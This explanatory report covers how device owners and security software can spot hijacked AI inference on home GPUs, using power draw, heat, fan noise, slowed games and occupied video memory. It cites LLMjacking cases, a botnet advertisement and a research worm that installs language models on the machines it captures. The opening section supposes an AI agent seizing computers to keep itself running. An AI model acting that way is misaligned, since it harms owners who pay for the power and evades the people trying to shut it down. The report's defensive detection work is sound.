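# How device owners and security software can detect hijacked GPU inference

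## What hijacked inference is and what it needs from a computer

Inference means running a trained AI model to get an answer to a request. Hijacked inference is inference run on a device without the owner's permission. A criminal might do this for free computing power, and an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by issuing commands and using software tools) might do it to keep itself running. The GPU, the graphics processor that home computers use for games and video, does most of the computation, and the owner pays for the electricity.

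There are few confirmed cases of hijacked inference on home computers, so much of what defenders know comes from cryptojacking, the mining of cryptocurrency on a device without its owner's permission. Cryptojacking also steals computing time, and criminals have been doing it for years.

### Weights, tokens and video memory

A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training produces. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can download such an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, with no account and no supervision by the developer. The model handles both the prompt (the text that goes in) and the answer as sequences of tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones.

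Even a model suited to a home computer often has several gigabytes of weights. Quantization shrinks them by storing each weight in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the space to roughly a quarter, usually with some loss of quality. For fast inference, the weights must be in video memory (VRAM), the memory on the graphics card itself, because the GPU can read it many times faster than it can fetch data from the rest of the computer. The amount of VRAM therefore largely determines which models a machine can run at a useful speed.

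### One request, from file to text

Hijacked inference starts with a model file on disk. Düzgün (2026) explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that people usually share models for local use in a format called GGUF. The file also contains a chat template, which the software uses to format each prompt. An intruder who brings their own model has to download it, which causes a large network transfer and leaves a large new file in storage. The absence of a download doesn't rule out hijacking, because browsers now ship with small local models, and Lucas (2026) showed in *Living off the Local Model* that an intruder already on the machine could misuse one.

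Next, a program loads the model. It reads the file from disk, which causes a burst of activity that the operating system can measure, and copies the weights into video memory. The weights normally stay there while the program keeps the model ready, even when the GPU is idle between requests, so occupied memory can be a steadier sign of inference than GPU load.

The request may come from another program on the same computer or over the network. If it comes over the network, the prompt and the answer cross the owner's connection, but they are text and tiny compared with the model file. The software converts the prompt into tokens and then starts inference, which has two phases.

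In prefill, the GPU processes all the tokens of the prompt in parallel, limited mainly by its arithmetic speed. It stores intermediate values for every token so far in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. The cache also sits in video memory and grows with the length of the text.

In decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. Each step requires the GPU to load all the weights and the cache from memory to produce a single token, as *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026) explains, so memory speed is the main limit. For a model that uses all its weights for every token and serves one request at a time, the ceiling is simple to work out:

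tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ (size of weights + size of cache)

If a card reads 500 gigabytes per second from its memory, and the model's weights and cache take up 10 gigabytes, it can produce at most 50 tokens per second, no matter how fast it does arithmetic.

The two phases use power differently. Prefill draws high power but finishes quickly, while decode draws less and goes on for many steps, according to *The Cost of Context* (2026). *Small Talk, Big Impact* (2026) broke energy use down by component and found that the GPU uses by far the most in both phases, while the main processor and system memory add little. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) found that decode takes most of the time when inputs are short, but prefill does beyond a certain input length. An agent that keeps rereading long records of its own work would probably spend more of its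 time in prefill than a chatbot that answers short questions, so there may be no single power pattern for defenders to look for.

Data centers often run prefill and decode on separate machines. *HyPAIC* (2026), a design study for personal AI computers, notes that a personal computer usually has to run both. Both patterns would therefore appear on the same card.

On many home machines, the model does not fit in the graphics card's memory. *Layer-wise CPU-GPU Scheduling for LLM Inference on Memory-Limited Consumer GPUs* (2026) measured this case on a consumer desktop. The software kept the leftover weights in system memory and sent them to the card when needed, and these transfers took up most of the running time. The alternative is to let the main processor do part of the work. The GPU computed more than 100 times faster than the processor, and in prefill the gap could exceed 1,000 times.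 Even so, during decode the processor finished its share sooner than the weights could have been transferred. Hijacked inference on a modest PC could therefore show up in system memory and processor load as well as on the graphics card, and it would be slow.

At the end, the program converts the tokens back into text and sends the answer to whoever made the request. The weights may stay loaded in memory for the next request. The weights file remains on disk until someone deletes it, and the operating system may have recorded that the program ran.

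### The software that might notice

Two kinds of endpoint security software, which protects individual devices, could detect these traces. Antivirus scans files and running programs for known malware and suspicious behavior, and blocks or removes what it finds. EDR (endpoint detection and response) is business software that continuously records activity on a device, such as which programs start and what they connect to, and raises alerts for analysts to investigate. Home users commonly have antivirus but rarely EDR.

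Device owners and security software have dealt with cryptojacking for years, and some of that experience applies to hijacked inference. Miners and hijacked models both take processing time, and both are worth more to an intruder the longer they go unnoticed. Unlike a miner, a model needs a file of weights, and it runs when a request arrives, while a miner tends to run continuously.

The two crimes can also target the same machines. The internet infrastructure company Akamai set up a decoy model server, and one attack on it delivered a program that opened a back door and could install a cryptocurrency miner.

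### Three kinds of stolen inference

News reports and security companies use overlapping names for thefts that leave quite different evidence. In the strict sense, hijacked inference means that an intruder installs a model on a victim's PC and runs it there. The victim's machine then shows every trace described above, from the new file to the load on the GPU, and the owner has no innocent reason to expect any of them.

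In a different kind of theft, the attacker uses a model server that the owner already runs. Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models at home or at work, can accept requests over a network, and some owners leave it open to the internet. Sysdig, a cloud security company, cites a count of roughly 175,000 exposed Ollama servers in more than 130 countries. The industry calls the misuse of such servers LLMjacking. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes it as hijacking computing power and someone else's neural network for personal gain.

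There is far more evidence for this than for installed models. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes a decoy AI service, run by the security company Symantec, that logged more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses, though most of the requests were scouting or attempts with stolen credentials. One group sent the decoy complete instructions for an attack agent, expecting a real model to carry them out. On June 12, 2026, Sysdig saw an attacker use an exposed model to direct an automated hacking tool. QiAnXin XLab's *NadMesh Botnet Analysis* describes a botnet, a network of infected computers under one operator's control, that searches for Ollama and similar services and puts them first in its queue of targets.

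On an exposed server, the model file and the inference program belong to the owner, so finding them doesn't show that the server has been hijacked. But the GPU load, heat and incoming requests are the same as in a full hijacking, so evidence from exposed servers is useful for those traces.

Thieves also steal cloud accounts, or the API keys (passwords that programs use) that give access to commercial models. Techzine's *first large scale llmjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports on a marketplace that resold access to more than 30 model providers at reduced prices. Its suppliers scanned for exposed AI systems, and decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions in the campaign. When thieves use a stolen cloud account, the model runs in the provider's data center, not on the victim's GPU. The use itself appears on the bill and in the provider's records, but nothing on a home PC would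 reveal it.

### How real the prospect is

Flare, a company that monitors underground forums, found a post advertising a botnet called Mycelium. The post is the most direct evidence of criminals who would run models on other people's computers as a business. Morag (2026), in *Mycelium Framework*, calls it the first offering Flare has seen that presents a botnet as a service for AI computation. According to the seller, the software runs on Windows and Linux and sorts infected machines by what they can contribute: processor, GPU, local models, stolen API keys, or open browser sessions. A controller then assigns the work. Machines with stolen access to leading commercial models would get the most valuable jobs, those with a local model would write spam and draft phishing messages in bulk, and those with only a processor would do preparatory tasks.

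The seller supplied no source code or proof that the product works, and Flare found nothing else about it in further searches. Morag concedes that the advertisement may be fake. The argument for taking it seriously is that nearly every component has appeared in earlier malware and only the combination is new. That makes the product feasible but doesn't show that it exists. The scheme Morag describes also relies heavily on models and accounts that victims already have, so it is weaker evidence that anyone is placing new models on home PCs.

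The technical evidence is stronger. For *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, that uses an open-weight language model to plan its actions. The worm is designed to install the model on any machine it takes over that has a suitable GPU. Copies on weaker machines send their requests to those GPU machines. The researchers, most of them at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. It copied itself to an average of 20.4 of them. Each target took hundreds of calls to the model, and the worm needed about five days to reach half the network.

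In the headline runs, Guan and colleagues ran the model on a shared pool of 30 GPUs rather than on hijacked machines, so that they could run many experiments at once. Each experiment had about as much capacity as a worm that had already captured a few GPU machines, and they acknowledge that the spreading times may be optimistic for a worm that starts with just one. They tested the installation step separately, on machines with real GPUs to which the worm already had full access. The worm got the model running and launched a working copy of itself in 68.8% of 32 attempts, compared with 93.8% for a copy that did not need its own model. Setting up the model software and its dependencies accounted for most of the gap. Guan and colleagues expect better engineering to close much of it, which seems plausible because the obstacles were ordinary installation problems.

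The laboratory was also easy to attack, because every machine had at least one planted weakness and none ran antivirus or EDR. Even quantized, the model needed a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, several times what a typical gaming card has, so this worm is best suited to data centers, research clusters and professional workstations. Guan and colleagues argue in an online overview of the research that the computing power available to such attackers will grow as more consumer devices become able to run language models. They never released the worm, and they gave it no means of hiding. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats the experiment as better evidence that such a worm can adapt than that it can operate covertly. How it would perform against security software is unknown.

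### Why detection matters for self-sustaining agents

A company that sells access to its models can refuse a request, slow down a customer or close an account. None of these measures affect a model that someone runs from downloaded weights on hijacked hardware. Stopping it depends on the people who own and defend the machines, who must first detect it.

Cleaning only some of the infected machines may not be enough. In the design by Guan and colleagues, when one GPU machine disappears, the worm's remaining copies redirect their requests to another, and they can break into a cleaned machine again. *Compositional Threat Analysis* adds that a worm of this kind could outlast the removal of its original attacker, although patching, isolating infected machines and dividing networks into separate segments would still stop its spread. Of these measures, only isolation requires someone to have found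 the infected machines first.

Guan and colleagues set the worm its goal, so the experiment doesn't test whether an AI agent would seize computers unprompted. It does show two weaknesses such an agent would have. The worm spreads slowly because it makes hundreds of model calls per target. This gives defenders days to respond, much longer than older worms did, though faster hardware and more efficient models will shorten that time. The worm also depends on machines with GPUs to run the model. Only five of the 33 machines in the test network counted as GPU hosts, and a copy on any of the others cannot plan its next move unless a GPU machine answers its calls. If defenders found and disconnected every machine running the model, the remaining copies would be unable to reason.

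## Power draw, heat and fan noise

A graphics card draws several times as much power during inference as it does when idle, and nearly all of that power turns into heat that the fans must remove. An owner might notice a higher reading on a power meter, a warm case or louder fans. Games and video rendering have the same effects, so these signs are most informative when the computer should be idle.

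### Why prefill draws more power than decode

A chip uses more power when more of its circuits work at once. Prefill keeps the arithmetic units busy because the GPU applies each weight it fetches to many tokens, while decode applies it to one. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* compared the two phases on an Nvidia A100, a data center GPU. In the layers that hold most of a typical model's weights, the chip did about 95 calculations per byte fetched during prefill and about 8 during decode. For much of decode, the arithmetic units wait for data and draw less power.

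*BitPrefill* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) measured power draw during prefill and decode on an RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card, using a model with 3 billion weights. In a standard 16-bit format, the card drew 350 watts in prefill and 269 in decode. Prefill also drew more power than decode with three other sets of low-level software, some of which used lower-precision numbers, but the figures fell as low as 275 watts for prefill and 202 for decode. A defender therefore can't look up a single expected wattage for a given model on a given card.

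The step between the phases is also hard to see from outside because prefill is often very short. The RTX 4090 took only 41 milliseconds to read a 512-token prompt, and Chen and colleagues had to replay each phase for three seconds to get a stable reading. In *WattsOnAI*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead put a 15-second pause between the phases. On their server GPU, power peaked nearly 90 watts higher and fluctuated more in prefill than in decode. Normal use has no such pause, so a display that updates once a second would blend the two phases.

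Over a whole request, decode usually uses more energy than reading the prompt because it lasts longer. On the RTX 4090, reading the 512-token prompt used about 17 joules and writing each token used about 3. A 300-token answer would need roughly 900 joules, more than 50 times as much as the prompt. *A Systematic Characterization* found the same pattern on the A100. Lengthening the prompt from 16 to 2,048 tokens barely changed the total energy, while each additional output token added 1.72 joules.

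Much longer prompts raise both the power draw and the energy used per token of output. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (Knoop and Holtmann, 2026) tested an 8-billion-weight model on recent gaming cards, with several requests running at once. The RTX 5090 drew 309 watts with short prompts, 353 with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and 390 with prompts of about 32,000. The longest prompts took about 90 times as much energy per token of output as the short ones, partly because the card handled many more of the short requests at once. An agent with long inputs could therefore use far more of the owner's electricity than a chatbot that writes the same amount of text.

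### Measurements on consumer cards

Two more studies cover cheaper hardware. *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (Zähl, Dalipaj and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 small models through Ollama on an RTX 4060 Ti, a mid-range desktop card. *LLM Inference at the Edge* (Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues, 2026) tested one very small model on a gaming laptop, two phones and a single-board computer.

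Hardware reviews give figures for the same or similar cards in other uses. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Founders Edition Review* measured the RTX 5090 at idle, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090 Founders Edition review* measured it in a demanding game. The FPS Review's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5080 Founders Edition Video Card Review* (2025) gives gaming temperatures for the RTX 5080 and, for comparison, the RTX 4090. HWCooling's *GeForce RTX 5090 Founders Edition* and CGMagazine give the rated power of the larger cards.

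| Card | Model | Source and method | Power in inference | GPU temperature in inference | Same card in other states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4050 laptop, on battery | 1.5 billion weights, 4-bit | Tummalapalli and colleagues: card's own sensor, every 0.1 s | 34 W | 65 °C on average, 70 °C at most | GPU idle 2 W; rated 75 W |
| RTX 4060 Ti | 0.5 to 7 billion weights | Zähl and colleagues: card's own sensor, every 0.5 s | 63–130 W on average, peaks of 101–140 W | 57–65 °C | idle with a model loaded 12–26 W; idle about 41 °C |
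| RTX 4090 | 3 billion weights, 16-bit | Chen and colleagues: card's own sensor, every 0.02 s, each phase replayed for 3 s | 350 W in prefill, 269 W in decode | – | rated 450 W; about 71 °C in games |
| RTX 5060 Ti | 8 billion weights | Knoop and Holtmann: Nvidia's monitoring software, several requests at once | 124–128 W | – | – |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 8 billion weights | Knoop and Holtmann: same method | 202–208 W | – | rated 300 W |
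| RTX 5090 | 8 billion weights | Knoop and Holtmann: same method | 309–390 W | – | idle about 30 W; 572 W and about 80 °C in a demanding game |

On the three large cards with a known power rating, inference drew 54% to 78% of that rating, far above idle but below the heaviest gaming load. Power draw in this range doesn't distinguish inference from gaming, because games vary widely too. Tom's Hardware found that most of its test games stayed well under the RTX 5090's limit.

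None of these tests ran a cryptocurrency miner. A miner's power draw depends on the coin, because some mining algorithms mostly use the GPU's memory, some mostly use its arithmetic units, and others run on the CPU instead.

The figures in the table cover the graphics card alone. A meter at the wall also counts the processor, memory, fans and losses in the power supply. *TokenPowerBench* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that GPUs typically use over 60% of the energy in a server running inference, and fans only a few percent. The split will differ in a home PC, but the wall reading must still be higher than the card's.

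Tummalapalli and colleagues label the laptop's 34 watts as system power, but they recorded it with nvidia-smi, an Nvidia tool that reads the graphics card's power draw. The whole laptop probably drew more. Its battery lost 12% of its charge over 20 requests, which took about five and a half minutes. If the battery held around 55 watt-hours, a common size for such laptops, the laptop was using about 70 watts.

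### How power becomes heat

A graphics card does no lasting mechanical work, so nearly all the power it draws becomes heat. A metal heat sink takes the heat from the chip, and fans blow it into the surrounding air. A better cooler keeps the chip cooler and may be quieter, but, as TechPowerUp notes, it doesn't reduce the heat that ends up in the room. A card that draws 250 watts for hours gives off about a quarter as much heat as a one-kilowatt heater. That could be noticeable in a small closed room but would be easy to miss in a large or drafty one.

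Temperature is a poor guide to power because it depends heavily on the cooler. The laptop GPU reached 70 °C while drawing about 34 watts, whereas the desktop RTX 4060 Ti drew up to 130 watts on average and leveled off at 65 °C or below. Temperatures differ even between cards with the same chip. In *ASUS GeForce RTX 5080 Noctua Edition 16 GB GPU Review*, Mujtaba ran a game for 30 minutes on eight versions of the RTX 5080 and recorded temperatures from 56 to 68 °C. Nvidia's own version was the hottest, and it reached 71 °C in a separate test by The FPS Review. An owner would learn more by comparing a computer's temperature with its own past readings than with a figure from the internet.

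Heat also builds up slowly. The RTX 4060 Ti took up to a minute to reach a steady temperature, and the laptop GPU climbed from 55 to 70 °C over several minutes of back-to-back requests. The RTX 5090, running a game that drew 572 watts, took more than 15 minutes to reach a steady temperature. A long series of requests would therefore keep a GPU steadily warm, while a single request might barely raise its temperature.

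The same work produces different signs on a laptop, which has less room for heatsinks and airflow. Its processor and GPU sit close together and often share heat pipes and fans. In the test by Tummalapalli and colleagues, the processor averaged 87.5 °C even though the model ran on the GPU. Some of that heat may have come from the GPU and some from the processor's own work running the software, but the test didn't separate the two. The owner can also feel the heat through the keyboard. Inference drains the battery quickly too. At the measured rate, a full charge would last about 45 minutes.

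Battery power also limited this laptop's GPU to about 35 watts, less than half of the up to 75 watts it could draw when plugged in. With the higher limit, the same work might finish sooner but would probably make the machine hotter and louder. A desktop has no such limit and no battery to drain. It usually has a larger cooler and often stands on the floor, so its owner is more likely to hear the fans than to feel the heat.

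A device that can't shed heat fast enough slows down to avoid damage. The phones in the same study, which have no fans, slowed down quickly. An iPhone 16 Pro lost about 40% of its top speed within three requests. Neither the laptop nor the RTX 4060 Ti slowed down because of heat, so a hijacked PC probably won't overheat or shut off.

### What the fans sound like

Many desktop cards stop their fans when idle and start them once the chip reaches a set temperature. On a card that Igor's Lab tested in *Fan curve and operating noise ("volume")*, the fans started at 30% of their control range. The starting temperature was well below the 57 to 65 °C that Zähl and colleagues measured during inference. On a card with similar settings, running a model for more than a few moments would probably start the fans. In a quiet room, a fan that starts while nobody is using the computer may be easier to notice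 than one that gets a little louder.

Published noise levels depend on where the reviewer puts the microphone. Tom's Hardware measured 50 decibels from the RTX 5090 at a distance of 10 centimeters. KitGuru's *Nvidia RTX 5090 Review* reports 39 decibels for the same card at one foot. The two tests used different games, but for a small source of sound, the extra distance alone would lower the reading by about 10 decibels. The background level was around 32 decibels in both test rooms, so the card was audible in both. Someone sitting a meter or two from a closed case would hear less than either figure suggests.

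These tests used games, and running a model on the same card would usually be quieter because it draws less power. The smaller cards may be hard to hear. A card that drew just over 160 watts produced 30.9 decibels in a game, and Igor's Lab called its fans barely audible in *Fan curve and operating noise ("loudness")*. The RTX 4060 Ti and RTX 5060 Ti drew less than that during inference. A good cooler can make even a powerful card hard to hear. In KitGuru's *ASUS RTX 5080 Noctua Edition Review*, the tester couldn't measure the card's noise under a gaming load because it was below the room's background level.

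Silence is weak evidence that a computer is idle. Fan noise at an unexpected time is somewhat better evidence that it is busy, but dust or a hot day can also cause the noise, and the computer may only be running a system update or a video call.

### Coil whine

Some cards also buzz or whine under load because their voltage regulators switch current on and off rapidly. HWCooling's *Test of coil whine across two samples of the same graphics cards* explains that this switching makes wire coils vibrate, and their windings knock against each other or the core. The noise can begin as soon as the load does, whereas fan noise rises only after the chip warms up.

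Coil whine is measurable, but no particular pitch shows that a GPU is running a language model. HWCooling tested an RTX 4090 in one game and found the strongest tones at about 196, 1,046 and 5,270 hertz. The lowest may come from the fans, since Igor's Lab traced a peak near 200 hertz on another card to the fan motors and found coil buzz at higher frequencies. Two samples of one card model sounded different, with one noisier between 6,500 and 7,500 hertz. HWCooling's *Which combo whines the least?* reports that changing the power supply can also suppress one tone and bring out another.

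The evidence from actual inference is anecdotal. On the MacRumors forum, the user johnalan posted a recording of coil whine from a laptop running a language model and said the whine stopped in low power mode. Another user heard the noise from one Mac while running a local model, and much less from an older Mac running the same model. An owner who knows how a computer normally sounds might recognize a new whine as a sign of heavy work, but couldn't tell from the sound whether a model, a game or a 3D render was causing it.

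### Average power and duty cycle

A meter that adds up energy over hours or days doesn't show how much power a model draws at its busiest. It shows the average, which depends on the duty cycle, the share of time in which the GPU is working:

average power = idle power + duty cycle × (active power − idle power)

An RTX 5090 that draws 30 watts when idle and 353 during inference averages 353 watts at a 100% duty cycle. If the GPU works a quarter of the time, the average falls to 30 + 0.25 × 323, or about 111 watts. The owner would notice the same noise and heat during each busy period, but the meter would record less than a third as much energy overall.

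Active power is an average over prefill and decode, weighted by the time each phase takes. With the figures from Chen and colleagues, prefill for a 512-token prompt takes 41 milliseconds at 350 watts, and decoding a 32-token answer takes about 377 milliseconds at 269 watts. The average is about 277 watts, close to the decode figure. It would be even closer with longer answers, and would move toward the prefill figure with longer prompts.

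A GPU draws little power while it holds a model in video memory with no request to answer. The RTX 4060 Ti drew 12 to 26 watts in this state. An owner using a wall meter would have trouble distinguishing that from an ordinary idle computer.

Average power is a reasonable test for continuous cryptocurrency mining, which has a duty cycle close to 100%. A hijacked model with a steady queue of requests would look much the same, but one that answers a few requests a day would hardly change the average, even if each request put a heavy load on the GPU.

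The formula also assumes that the computer would otherwise have been on and idle. If the owner had left it asleep or switched off, all the power it draws while running a model is extra, including what the processor and other parts use. A PC that is awake at night after its owner put it to sleep is worth investigating, even if the GPU is idle.

### What it adds to the electricity bill

Suppose that hijacked inference makes a desktop draw 250 watts more than it would at idle. A card like the RTX 4090 or RTX 5090 could easily account for that. If it runs around the clock, the extra energy is 0.25 kilowatts × 24 hours, or 6 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a day. If it runs four hours a day, it adds 1 kWh a day. Zähl and colleagues put the average European household price at about €0.30 per kWh, which gives the following costs:

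| Extra load | Energy per day | Energy in 30 days | Cost in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 W, around the clock | 6 kWh | 180 kWh | €54 |
| 250 W, four hours a day | 1 kWh | 30 kWh | €9 |
| 113 W, around the clock | 2.7 kWh | 81 kWh | €24 |

The last row uses the largest increase above idle that Zähl and colleagues measured on the RTX 4060 Ti. This may be closer to what the owner of an ordinary gaming PC would face, although it excludes the rest of the computer.

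Zähl and colleagues estimate from their measurements that even the least efficient local model they tested would use about 7.5 kWh a year to answer 100 questions a day at 300 tokens per answer. That much electricity costs a little over €2. An intruder who sent the same number of requests would add about as much to the owner's bill.

Whether an owner would notice the extra consumption depends on how much electricity the home normally uses and how much that varies. In a home that uses 300 kWh a month, an extra 180 kWh raises consumption by 60%, which is hard to miss for anyone who reads the bill. In a home that uses 900 kWh, it adds 20%, and air conditioning in a hot month could easily add as much. An extra 30 kWh is 10% in the first home and about 3% in the second, and guests, a cold week or more frequent use of a tumble dryer could explain either. Because the weather affects consumption,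 the same month of the previous year is usually a better comparison than the previous month. Comparing kilowatt-hours is more reliable than comparing euros, since a change in the price per kWh can hide a change in use.

### What each kind of meter can show

A plug-in power meter goes between the computer and the wall socket. It gives the clearest reading of any household option because it measures the computer alone. An increase of 100 or 250 watts shows up within seconds, and most meters also add up the energy used over days. The meter doesn't rely on the computer's own software, which an intruder with full control of the machine could have altered. It can't identify the program responsible, and it is too slow to separate prefill from decode. The owner also needs to know the computer's idle power draw, ideally measured before any suspicion arises. On a laptop, battery charging complicates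 the reading.

A smart meter records the electricity use of the whole home, typically at intervals of 15 minutes to an hour, so it can't single out the computer. Its readings are most useful overnight, when little is running apart from the refrigerator, the router and devices on standby. An extra 250 watts could double a home's consumption at that time, and the increase would recur night after night. In the evening, the same load would be mixed up with cooking, lighting and television. An owner could switch the computer off at the wall for a few nights and see whether the overnight reading falls. A drop would show that the computer was using the power, but not why.

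A monthly electricity bill shows only total use, and it arrives weeks late. It can reveal a large, continuous load in a home with steady habits, but it doesn't show which device used the power or at what time of day. If the supplier estimated the reading, the bill may not reflect the extra use at all.

Grid operators could in principle search smart meter data for unusual loads automatically. *Efficient Power Theft Detection for Residential Consumers Using Mean Shift Data Mining* (2019) did this for electricity theft and illegal overloads (abnormally high consumption). The method uses no hardware beyond the smart meter. It simplifies the consumption data and sorts them into clusters, so that records that don't fit a home's usual behavior stand out. Of the two clustering methods compared, one did better when consumption differed from the usual level by less than 40%, and the other did better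 with larger differences. In the example above, the continuous 250-watt load would be a small difference for the home that uses 900 kWh a month and a large one for the home that uses 300.

The overload results are the closest match to hijacked inference, but the study didn't cover miners, models or any other computer load. A new electric heater or car charger would also change a home's consumption pattern, and is far more likely than a hijacked GPU. The study excluded businesses because their consumption varies too much, and households with irregular habits would pose the same problem. Researchers have also tried to track a GPU's work through the magnetic field of its supply current, which can reveal changes that a household meter averages out.

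## Slower programs, occupied memory and what owners notice

Heat and fan noise are easiest to interpret when a computer should be idle. While the owner is using it, slower programs may be a more obvious sign of hijacked inference. A hidden model can slow other programs because it shares GPU time with them and its weights fill video memory that a game or video editor needs.

### Taking turns on the GPU

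Manufacturers design home graphics cards for one active program at a time, as Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Nixie*. When a game and a model both need the card, it switches between them. Under Linux, Nvidia's driver puts graphics and general computation, which includes most inference, into separate groups, and the GPU gives each group a short slice of time in turn, according to *VUDA* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The game has to wait during the model's turn. Windows can also interrupt one program's GPU work to run another's, according to Microsoft's *The role of the Windows Display Driver Model in the DWM*.

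Whether an owner notices hijacked inference slowing a game depends on how much spare time the game has in each frame. At 60 frames per second, the game must finish each frame within 16.7 milliseconds. Xu, Hu and colleagues ran a game-like renderer on an RTX 4090 while small language models continuously read long prompts. The renderer alone needed 67% to 78% of the time available for each frame, which left about 4 to 5 milliseconds. With the card's default way of sharing the GPU between programs, at least one frame in a hundred was late, or roughly one every two seconds.

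Frames can be late even when the GPU has enough time overall. In a virtual reality test on the same card, rendering and a second computing task together needed about 91% of the GPU's time. A third of the frames still missed their deadline, presumably because the card was often busy with the other task when a frame was due.

Default sharing can also favor the game. In another of their tests, graphics kept 92% of its normal speed while a competing computation kept only 8%. At that rate, a game running at 40 frames per second would drop to about 37, which few players would notice, and a hidden model would be very slow. However, according to Nvidia's *GPU Scheduling for AI*, a guide for game developers, CUDA, the company's software for general computation on GPUs, normally defaults to a mode that favors computation over graphics. The guide describes the mode as a hint to the hardware and warns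 that results vary with the workload and the card.

A model probably disrupts a game more while reading a long prompt (prefill) than while writing an answer (decode). *Characterizing Mobile SoC for Accelerating Heterogeneous LLM Inference* (2025) ran a demanding game on a phone alongside a model with 8 billion weights. With all the inference on the GPU, the game's frame rate fell to zero during prefill because the model's work filled the GPU's queue. During decode, which puts less load on the GPU, the game ran at 46 frames per second. Versions of the inference software that gave the GPU only a small part of the work did not affect the frame rate.

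A desktop card is much faster than a phone's GPU, so the freezes would be shorter. The RTX 4090 that took 41 milliseconds to process a 512-token prompt would delay two or three frames at most. An agent that kept rereading long records could cause longer and more frequent interruptions.

Sharing a GPU slows some programs more than others. For *ConsumerBench*, Gu, Kadekodi and colleagues (2025) ran a chatbot, an image generator and a live captioning program together on a workstation card with enough memory for all three. The average captioning delay rose 12.4-fold because the captioning program's many small tasks waited behind the image generator's large ones. The chatbot also slowed down, but the image generator ran about as fast as it did alone. An owner who generates images might therefore see little change while a hidden language model on the same card slows down.

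Many owners rarely use the GPU heavily enough to notice any of this. Writing documents and reading web pages hardly use it, and *Apto* (2026), a study of inference on shared PCs, describes competition for the GPU as less common on machines used mainly for such tasks. The signal is most useful to people who play games, edit video, render 3D scenes or run their own models.

### When video memory runs out

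Sharing GPU time often adds only a few milliseconds to each frame of a game, but a shortage of video memory can slow the game much more. Windows lets programs claim more video memory than the card has. According to Microsoft's *Paging Video Memory Resources*, data that the GPU is about to use must be in video memory, but Windows can move idle data to system memory and bring it back when needed. Windows also gives each program a memory budget but, according to Microsoft, generally enforces it only when memory is short.

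*cudaMalloc with sysmem fallback*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, explains that AI programs on Windows also ask the operating system for video memory and do not control where it puts their data. The writer had seen several programs together allocate more memory than a card had.

Programs slow down when their data moves from the graphics card's memory to system memory, which is slower. An RTX 5060 Ti can read its own memory at up to 448 gigabytes per second, while TechSpot, a hardware review site, puts the peak speed of system memory at around 96 gigabytes per second. The data must also cross the PCI Express link between the card and the rest of the computer, which can be slower still.

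Suppose a hijacked PC has a graphics card with 8 GB of memory. The intruder's model has 5 GB of weights and needs another 1 GB for its cache and other working data. These sizes are realistic, since Nvidia's *Project G-Assist* page recommends 4.5 GB of free video memory, on top of what a game uses, for an assistant with 8 billion weights that runs on gaming cards. If the owner then starts a game that needs 6 GB, the two programs need 12 GB between them. That means 4 GB must go into system memory, and slightly more if the desktop and browser also use video memory.

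If the model is idle, Windows can move most of its weights out of GPU memory to make room for the game. Over a link that carries 16 GB per second, moving 4 GB takes a quarter of a second. The owner might notice only that the game takes slightly longer to start, even though the hijacked model is still loaded.

If the model receives a request during the game and the game keeps its 6 GB, the model has only 2 GB on the card. The GPU must then fetch the other 4 GB over the link for every token, which limits the model to about 4 tokens per second. The limit would be about 75 if all 6 GB of the model were in the RTX 5060 Ti's memory.

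If Windows moves the game's data out instead, the owner's game can slow down. At 60 frames per second, the same link can carry only about 0.27 GB during each frame, so any frame that needs more than that from system memory will be late.

Windows may also keep moving data back and forth as both programs use the card. Xu, Wang and colleagues calculated the slowdown this would cause under Nvidia's unified virtual memory, a similar system for sharing memory between the card and the rest of the computer. When two models that each need 24 GB take turns on a 32 GB card, each step moves at least 16 GB, and the transfers alone would make the models 4 to 12 times slower. *Ember* (2026), which studied the same system, also found that performance collapses once the data in active use no longer fits on the card. According to Vulkan's *Hardware & VRAM Budgeting*, a guide for graphics programmers, a model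 can drop from about 50 tokens per second to single digits, and the frame rate of the program beside it can fall that low too.

Which program starts first also matters. Some inference programs check how much video memory is free before they load a model. If the game is already running, such a program may load part of the model into system memory and run that part on the main processor, as Windows Central's *When it comes to running Ollama on your PC for local AI* describes. The game keeps its video memory, but programs that rely on the processor may slow down. On a PC with little system memory, Windows might have to use the disk as overflow, which would make everything load more slowly.

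### What a memory shortage looks like

Comparing versions of a graphics card sold with different amounts of memory shows what an owner would see if a hidden model took up some of it. The RTX 5060 Ti comes with 8 or 16 GB and otherwise has the same chip, so memory explains most of the difference in speed. A hidden model using half of the 16 GB card's memory would leave a game about as much room as it has on the 8 GB card.

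The FPS Review's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5060 Ti 16GB vs 8GB Performance Review* (2026) compared the two cards in a range of games. They differed mainly in the 1% lows, a measure of speed during the slowest 1% of frames. The slowdown can appear suddenly. In *Doom: The Dark Ages*, the 16 GB card was only 4% faster on the 1% lows at one group of settings. After the testers turned on path tracing, a demanding lighting effect, the 8 GB card ran out of memory and the 16 GB card was 360% faster on average.

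An average frame rate can hide the problem. TechSpot measured an average of 50 frames per second on another 8 GB card, but the slowest frames were so slow that the reviewer called the card's performance completely broken. The player sees stutter, where the picture freezes for a moment and then jumps. An older Nvidia article for game developers lists overfilled video memory among the most common causes of stutter.

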